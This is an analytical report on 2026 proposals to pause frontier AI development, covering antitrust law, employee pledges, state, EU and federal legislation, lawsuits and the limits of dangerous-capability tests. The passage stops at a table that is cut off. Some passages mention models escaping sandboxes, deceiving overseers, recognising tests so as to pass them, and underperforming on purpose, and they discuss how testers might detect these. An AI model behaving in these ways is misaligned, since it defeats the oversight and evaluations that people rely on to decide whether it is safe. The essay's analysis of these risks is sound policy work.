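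In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate. Holland & Knight explains that this could mean shared checkpoints, at which a model with a given capability must pass specified alignment tests before its developer continues. It could also mean limits on computing power, on training runs or on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

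Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also called xAI). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the case rests largely on the leaders' public replies to the essay. The plaintiffs call these replies an agreement to slow progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies slowing down individually. The case looks weak, because saying that a slowdown would be good is different from agreeing to one. But it supports Felstead's point about cost, since the companies were sued before they had paused anything together.

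Officials have been reluctant to grant an antitrust exemption. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass one through Congress. AI companies also approached regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who called the bid "moat-digging", suspects that companies want both regulation and an exemption to keep out new competitors. David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, called it a ruse.

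These critics have a point, because the companies asking for permission to restrain competition are the ones that are ahead, and an industry trying to protect its profits would also talk about safety. A narrow exemption could reduce the risk, for example by covering only pauses that begin when a model fails an independent auditor's test, expire after a few months, and involve no discussion of prices or customers.

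The Justice Department has been somewhat more open. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department is considering new guidance, and that Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies can also ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that assured companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, developers could probably tell each other how an agent escaped its sandbox or how users had jailbroken a model. The notice in Alaga and Schuett's third step therefore looks fairly safe, as long as it describes the danger and doesn't mention release dates, but the same reasoning doesn't cover the pause that follows.

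Favourable guidance tells companies what the agencies will do, and judges may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind the courts. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Only Congress can fully protect a joint pause, and it may already have passed a law that could be used to do so. Alaga and Schuett suggest Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can shield companies that cooperate under government supervision, and which the government used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it for a pause would require an administration that wanted one, and President Trump has called fears that AI will destroy humanity a hoax.

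No agency appears to have approved a joint pause. The Justice Department and the FTC were already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition, and a third thought regulation would be better than either an exemption or guidance. A legal rule that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem, but Congress had passed no AI law when Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill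 to US lawmakers*.

### Employees who would stop together

The people who build the models face the same problem as the companies. Their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The subscribers' lawsuit cites the statement as an early sign of collusion. That claim seems weak, because American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

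Another proposal from 2026 goes further and asks the researchers themselves to stop. Each would pledge to leave capabilities work for a fixed number of months once enough colleagues at all the frontier companies had signed. A website would publish a running total for each company, with the names of the companies withheld. When the total reached the threshold, the signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal is modeled on a moratorium among biologists, who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

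As with the companies' contract, the threshold makes signing less risky. If the pledge needs 500 names and gets 300, nobody has to stop. The public would still learn that 300 people with inside knowledge were prepared to risk their jobs, which is stronger evidence of their concern than signatures on an open letter.

Researchers would find it much harder to stop work than to sign. Signatories who kept working would face no contractual penalty, while those who walked out could be dismissed. Foreign staff on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find another employer, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The organisers would also have to confirm that each signatory really works at a frontier company without creating a list that an employer could obtain, and the proposal does not identify a safe way to do this.

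A walkout may also accomplish less each year. If progress depends mostly on computing power, or if models do more of the research, a company can carry on for some time without many of its staff. Losing the engineers who keep large training runs going would probably matter most, but a threshold based only on the number of participants could be met without them.

### Developers outside the agreement

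A joint pause lets every capable developer that hasn't joined gain on those that have, and some of these developers are American. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't endorse Amodei's call, and argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. One estimate from spring 2026 put Meta and xAI two to five months behind the leader. If only OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for a year, either Meta or xAI could take the lead.

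Most people who raise this objection are thinking of China. An estimate from September 2026 put the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, six to eight months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure is rough and comes from a supporter of an international pause. It also excludes unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

*Coordinated Pausing* made three replies to this objection in 2023. The first was that American companies would not pause long enough for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. This reply works for a pause of a few weeks, but with a lead of six to eight months, a three-month pause could use up a third to a half of it. The scheme also requires a new pause each time a model fails, so three such pauses in quick succession could use up the whole lead.

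The second reply was that American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. That reply is still the best of the three, since a developer short of chips can't make full use of the time a pause gives it, but it holds only if the controls last and smugglers don't get around them. The third was that Chinese companies had little reason to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. That no longer holds, because Chinese developers have since released many strong models.

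There is now a better argument than the third, which is that a pause by the leaders would slow their followers too. Chinese companies have relied heavily on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leaders stop releasing stronger models, their followers will have less to copy. How much this would slow them is uncertain, and they would still catch up to some extent.

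Amodei's plan was to coordinate among democracies first and seek a global agreement with inspections later. Chinese state media criticized this plan. China Daily, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", and other commentary treated the call to slow down as a response to Chinese competition. The suspicion was reasonable, because Amodei had openly said he wanted to widen America's lead.

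Any agreement that included China would have to settle where each side stops. A common ceiling, such as a ban on models that pass a certain test, would let Chinese developers catch up with American ones. A freeze that held every company at its current level would preserve the American lead. Chinese companies therefore have reason to prefer the ceiling, while American companies have reason to prefer the freeze. If the pause starts only once both sides sign, either side can block it.

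## The view that the law should decide

A statute binds companies that would never sign a contract or make a promise. Meta and SpaceXAI could stay out of a pause that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to, but not one required by law. A law also outlasts a change of management. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas only a legislature can repeal a statute. Amodei himself wrote in November 2026, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

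A law also treats competitors alike. In the invented example of Alpha and Beta, each company earns one more unit by continuing, whatever the other does. If the law fines a company more than one unit for continuing, both do better by pausing, and neither has to trust the other. The same fine would stop Alpha even if it were far enough ahead to prefer a race, because it would still gain only one unit by racing. But if the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed two units.

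The usual objections to letting the law decide are that legislatures are slow and know too little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepted both as reasons for Anthropic's earlier caution. He wrote that a law in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks, so the company supported only laws that made developers disclose what they were doing. He changed his view after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity.

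### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei's June essay modelled its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation licensed and inspected by the government. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests pointed to an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four areas and protect it against political favouritism, but he did not specify how to protect it.

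Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious incidents within 15 days.

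Under the June proposal the government could stop a release, but a company could still have trained the same model and used it internally. Amodei's November essay largely closed that gap. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

1. They must assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
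2. A government body or an approved third party must test and audit them. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its internal use, following a clear procedure.
3. They must admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. They must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
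5. If a model reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching standard of safety and security, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The last principle is an if-then commitment with legal force, and the agency would judge whether the company had met it. The commitment depends on standards that Amodei, who called his essay an early outline, didn't try to write.

The fourth principle is the most novel. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports his reasoning that the wait would keep the loop of AI improving AI from running out of control, and give people time to test each model and strengthen its safeguards. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company might at first need 30 days to build a successor once its newest model can join the work, and later,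 when AI has sped up the process, almost no time.

| Wait after each model | Generations a year, with 30 days of building | Generations a year, with almost no building time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | No limit |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own trial) | 8 | 26 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

The wait therefore has the most effect when the danger of a runaway loop is greatest. But it limits only the number of generations, and each could be a large advance. Older models would also keep doing research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams (2026) reported. A company might also release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none was different enough to trigger the wait.

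The wait starts automatically, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous. But it also ends automatically unless the agency acts, so an understaffed agency might let it lapse, just as CAISI might let its deadline for evaluating models pass. A stricter version would last until the agency approved the model.

### Duties to publish and powers to stop

A law can require a company to publish a safety framework, require the company to follow it, or give an official the power to order a halt. The laws that American states have passed mostly do the first two. The table compares the main laws with the leading federal bill.

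| Law | Who can order a halt | What the order can stop | Evidence needed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | None, since there is no such power | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Nothing | None, since there is no such power | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
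| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A model's availability on the European market | Grounds for thinking the measure "necessary and appropriate", normally after an inquiry | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | The Secretary of Commerce | A frontier developer's activities, which the Secretary may suspend or restrict | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | $1 million per violation per day, under the rules on independent verification |

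SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the framework contains a promise to pause, breaking that promise is a violation, and California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that these duties cover.

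A law of this kind can also discourage firm promises. The attorney general can enforce a promise like "we will stop training if a model fails this test", but can enforce very little in "we will consider appropriate measures". A company's lawyers will presumably recommend the vaguer wording, even though graders such as Stelling and colleagues give more credit for the firm one.

New York came closer to a statutory stop. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the prohibition away before signing the bill and reduced the penalties to their present level. The signed law is similar to SB 53, with some improvements. Developers must describe their safety measures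 in detail and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will oversee compliance. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei counts among the transparency laws Anthropic helped pass.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any law already in effect. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a danger, and the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.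 These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The EU's powers have two limits. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it isn't clear that the Commission could halt a training run or purely internal use of a model. An American company could also respond to an order by withdrawing from Europe and continuing its work in the US.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories commit to a conditional pause at every stage of a model's life, proceeding with development, release or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. Signing is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

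### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has come closest to creating a power to order a stop with the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Like SB 53, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It would also require an annual third-party audit, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Whether that would exclude Accenture depends on whether its joint business with Anthropic counts as such an interest. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies would no longer write their rules entirely by themselves.

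These duties would begin for developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also be assessed by a government-licensed independent verification organisation. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule would give verifiers a reason to be strict, whereas most evaluators today have more to fear from annoying a developer than from missing a danger.

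The bill's standard for adequate protection is less demanding than it sounds, because it requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk only enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that believes its next model will cure several diseases could therefore justify a considerable chance of disaster, and the more optimistic its forecast, the more risk the standard would permit. Aviation regulators, by contrast, don't usually let an airline fly a less safe aircraft because the trip is important.

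Section 8 of the bill authorises the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if the harm is years away, so the Secretary could act early. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close. Congress should specify in the bill which meaning applies, since most of the value of a pause comes from stopping before the danger is immediate.

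ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill a mixed review. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November Trahan released a summary of a revised version but had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

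The new Congress should be more sympathetic. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the midterm elections. It also reports that more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strong bill needs Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found support in both parties for frameworks ranging from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence, but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

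### Holding a company to its word

Laws that aren't specific to AI can also deter companies from breaking a promise to pause. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often treated a broken privacy policy as deception, and it could treat a broken safety policy the same way. The case would be easiest if a company announced a halt to training and secretly continued, and harder if it openly changed its policy first, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, and many chatbot subscribers have never heard of the company's safety framework. If the FTC succeeded, it could make the promise legally binding through a 20-year order, with a penalty for each violation.

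SB 53 has its own version of this rule, which does not depend on what consumers cared about. It forbids developers from making false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, and forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Investors have a separate claim if a company misleads them about something important to the value of its shares, which is newly relevant to Anthropic. If it told shareholders it had stopped training a model but secretly continued, and it lost a tenth of its value when the truth came out, they could sue for their losses. But American courts often treat general statements of principle as too vague to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had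 broken its code of ethics, because the court considered the code aspirational. Anthropic also repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported. A shareholder who later complained that it had chosen one over the other would have been warned. These suits compensate shareholders for their losses and offer nothing directly to people whom a model endangers.

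Liability law protects people, at least after they have been harmed. A company that fails to take reasonable care can owe damages to the people it injures, and a plaintiff could use the company's own framework as evidence of the precautions it knew about. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal by a former government official, relies largely on liability. It would have courts deal with harm that has already happened, require developers to disclose how they manage risk, and leave the development of the technology unregulated. The advantage is that nobody has to predict which dangers will turn out to be real.

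The same feature makes liability a poor substitute for a pause. A court normally awards damages after an accident, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most about a tenth of their losses, so the company has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Amodei wants liability alongside regulation. He would also keep a company liable for failing to take reasonable care even if it had complied with every AI law, so that it couldn't use a regulator's approval as a defense. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points.

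Whistleblower protection helps enforce all of these laws, because outsiders rarely know that a company has broken a promise. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. Because Anthropic is now a public company, federal law also protects its employees when they report securities fraud, and those who report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission can receive a share of the penalty.

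SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to certain recipients, but outside evaluators are not on the list. An employee who takes a concern to METR would have to rely on company policy or another law for protection. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed say they were accused of taking concerns to METR too freely. Adding embedded evaluators to the list would be a small change that would greatly strengthen the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

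### Suits that ask for a halt

Several plaintiffs are asking courts to stop AI development rather than waiting for a legislature to act. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and by mid-November the judge had not ruled, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Among other things, they want the court to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

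This last request is a conditional pause supervised by a court. The condition for resuming would be very hard to meet because nobody knows how to ensure that a self-improving model is aligned, so an order worded this way might amount to a ban. It would also bind only OpenAI, whose spokesperson said in response to Florida's motion that policies should apply to the whole industry.

The broadest suit came on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five such practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.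 The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders on the danger and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety.

Suing under the Unfair Competition Law makes sense, since that law exists mainly to stop conduct and doesn't provide for damages. The nonprofits still face serious obstacles. They must show that they themselves lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made that easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that an association could count the resources it had diverted to fight a practice that threatened its mission. They must then persuade a judge that an activity is unlawful even though the legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate it without forbidding it. The judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced and supervise five companies' compliance, without technical staff to help.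 A court order for a general halt would be surprising. The suit could still matter if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, because the companies would have to reveal what they knew about their models' dangers.

### An unaccountable regulator

An official with the power to stop frontier development could misuse it. An administration could use a halt to punish a company whose leader had criticised the president, or to help a rival whose leader had donated to him. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length in his November essay about making AI trustworthy but ignored whether the regulators who could shut it down would be trustworthy too. That is a fair criticism of the essay, though in June Amodei had asked for limits on the power's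 scope and protection against favouritism.

American administrative law offers some protection. An agency usually has to give reasons for its decisions, and a court can set aside a decision it finds arbitrary. But courts are slow, so an agency's orders seem to need a quick appeal to experts at least as much as a private supervisor's would. A statute could also require the agency to publish the test results behind an order, with dangerous details redacted, so that outsiders could see whether it treated similar models alike.

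The government can interfere with AI companies even if Congress never creates a power to order pauses. Export controls already forced Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026, although Congress did not design them for judging whether a model is safe. A dedicated statute could at least specify what evidence an official needs to order a pause, how long the order lasts and how a company can appeal.

An official might also never use the power. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. A Secretary of Commerce appointed by the same president might never issue an emergency order, however good the evidence. One remedy is to give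 the power to an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, as FTC commissioners could once expect to. Fixed terms have become less reliable protection because President Trump has dismissed members of such commissions and argues that the Constitution lets him. Another remedy is to make the halt automatic when a model fails a specified test, so that an official has to act publicly to lift it.

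### Incumbents and empty filings

Le Pogam also argued that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The thresholds partly address this concern. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act as sparing smaller innovators, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI development can afford an audit. The bigger worry is who drafts the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. By his account, the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's principles would allow a block much earlier. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic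 supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project went further, arguing in an essay that Common Dreams quotes that nobody knows how to judge reliably what dangers a model may pose, so approving models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right about the science, a regulator with more legal power would still make the same mistakes, and those mistakes would carry more authority. This is a reason for rules that don't depend on test results, such as the waiting period or an outright ban.

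A company can also comply with a law on paper while running itself by other rules. Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that it says governs its work. He took this to show that a company will submit one version for the law and another "for real". The separation may be innocent, since a voluntary policy often contains ambitions that a sensible lawyer wouldn't turn into legal duties. But California presumably can't use the duty to follow the framework to fine a company for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

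Mowshowitz doubted that a legislature could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. Audits help only if the auditor checks the company's conduct as well as its documents. If a company has two sets of policies, an auditor who compared them and asked staff which one they consulted before the last release would learn more than one who confirmed that every required heading was present. A statute could also require a company to file every policy it uses to decide on training or release, and make the strictest version binding. The company might respond by promising less in all of them, which is why the minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act matter.

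### Federal law against state law

Most of the political debate over the federal bill has been about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The sponsors' first draft, in June 2026, would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. The narrower bill introduced in July left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, but it still barred them from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, as Amodei also wants, so more protective state laws would survive.

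Industry prefers one national rule. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group of technology companies, said on a panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". His group has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

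Fiefia's division seems sensible for the power to halt training, even if it is too restrictive for other duties. Reporting rules in several states mean more paperwork for a company, but if several states can order a halt, the most cautious of them decides for the whole country, at least if it is California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. A federal law could reserve the power to halt training for the federal government and still let states demand more disclosure, protect more whistleblowers and impose larger fines. But Congress hasn't yet created that power, and if it preempted the states before doing so, neither the federal government nor any state would have a law designed to stop a dangerous training run.

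## Whether tests can show danger in time for a pause

To order a conditional pause, a company that sets its own limits, an outside supervisor or a Secretary of Commerce needs evidence of danger before the harm occurs. The people who designed the first if-then commitments in 2023 expected dangerous-capability evaluations to provide that evidence. Testers have learned a lot since then, but models have also become harder to test.

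### Six kinds of trigger

Proposals for a pause rely on six main kinds of trigger, and a rule can combine several of them.

| Trigger | The pause starts when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | A model scores above a set level on a test | Abilities that the test does not cover, or that testers fail to draw out |
| Failure to rule a capability out | Testers cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Dangers nobody thought to test for (it also stops many harmless models) |
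| Missing safeguards | A model needs protections that the developer does not have | Protections that exist but do not work |
| Observed misconduct | A model breaks out of a test environment, deceives its overseers or does something similar | Misconduct that nobody notices, and anything a model has not done yet |
| Computing power used | Training takes more than a set number of operations | Gains from better methods and from work done after pretraining |
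| Rate of progress | Models improve faster than a set pace | A dangerous ability that arrives slowly |

Most safety frameworks use capability scores. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, developers have for a couple of years justified releases by arguing that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe. For example, a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon. This argument was reasonable while scores were low. When a model scores high, its developer can no longer rely on the argument but still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, because passing a quiz is much easier than making a weapon.

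Passing a test also proves more than failing one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about AI, and they think no amount of effort within current methods will remove this limit. Requiring a pause whenever testers can't rule an ability out accounts for the limit, but it leads to many more pauses.

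A missing safeguard is easier to establish than a dangerous capability, because the protections already exist or they don't, and outsiders can attack them to see whether they work. But someone must first decide that the model needs them, which usually requires knowing what it can do.

A pause triggered by misconduct requires no forecast, and a company can hardly dispute the misconduct, but the harm may already have begun. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the cyberattacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 all happened before release, so a trigger at release would have come too late. An earlier trigger could be set off too often. MacCarthy and Beier cite a press report that the companies are looking into tens of thousands of experiments that went wrong. If each one stopped the work, it would never restart, so the rule has to depend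 on the severity of the incident, which someone has to judge.

Computing power is the only one of the six that a developer can know with confidence before a model exists, and it is hard to dispute. But it has become a worse guide to ability. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Two models on the same side of a computing threshold can therefore differ a lot in ability. The threshold still seems useful for deciding which models to examine closely.

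The newest proposal is to measure the rate of progress. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that the figure could help with pacing AI development, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is one that has been through pretraining only. Perplexity is easy to compute and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. However, the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and a fall in perplexity doesn't show whether the model can now help with a weapon. The AI Futures Project proposes a broader index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private to make gaming harder. The index would be used to adjust how much computing power companies may use for development, which is a gentler response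 than a halt.

### How often a test is wrong

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. The test catches 8 dangerous models, and the other 2 pass and go ahead. It also raises 4.5 false alarms on average (5 percent of 90), so more than a third of the resulting pauses are needless.

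A stricter test misses fewer dangerous models but flags more safe ones. Suppose one version of a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and flags 5 percent of safe ones, while a stricter version catches 95 percent and flags 20 percent. Among 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, the stricter version would on average miss 0.5 dangerous models instead of 2 and flag 18 safe ones instead of 4.5. That is 1.5 fewer misses and 13.5 more needless pauses, so the stricter version is worth using if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a needless pause. An epidemic could easily do that much harm, but the company may still prefer the looser test because it pays for every needless pause and would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic.

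How much to trust an alarm also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, the original test still raises about 5 false alarms per 100 models and has an 80% chance of catching the dangerous one, so roughly six of every seven alarms are false. Two people who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to stop, because one of them thinks dangerous models are rare.

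A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two such tests that each catch 80 percent of dangerous models would together miss only 4 percent. But if a model passes the first test because it recognises that someone is testing it, it will probably pass the second for the same reason.

Nobody knows these error rates, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to try the tests on. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to hide an ability and then asking testers to find it. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect a model trained to underperform on AI research. The testers would train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether its scores jump, and have automated auditors search the company's own research for signs that the company taught the model to hold back.

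### How far below the danger level

Even a perfect test cannot detect danger that arises between it and the next test. In another invented example, a measured capability doubles every four months, a developer tests it every two months, and danger begins at a score of 100. Between tests the capability grows by a factor of the square root of two, or about 1.4. A model that scores 72 today could therefore pass 100 before the next test, so the score that triggers a pause must be no higher than about 71, and lower still to allow for other delays and errors.

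| What the margin has to allow for | Highest safe trigger |
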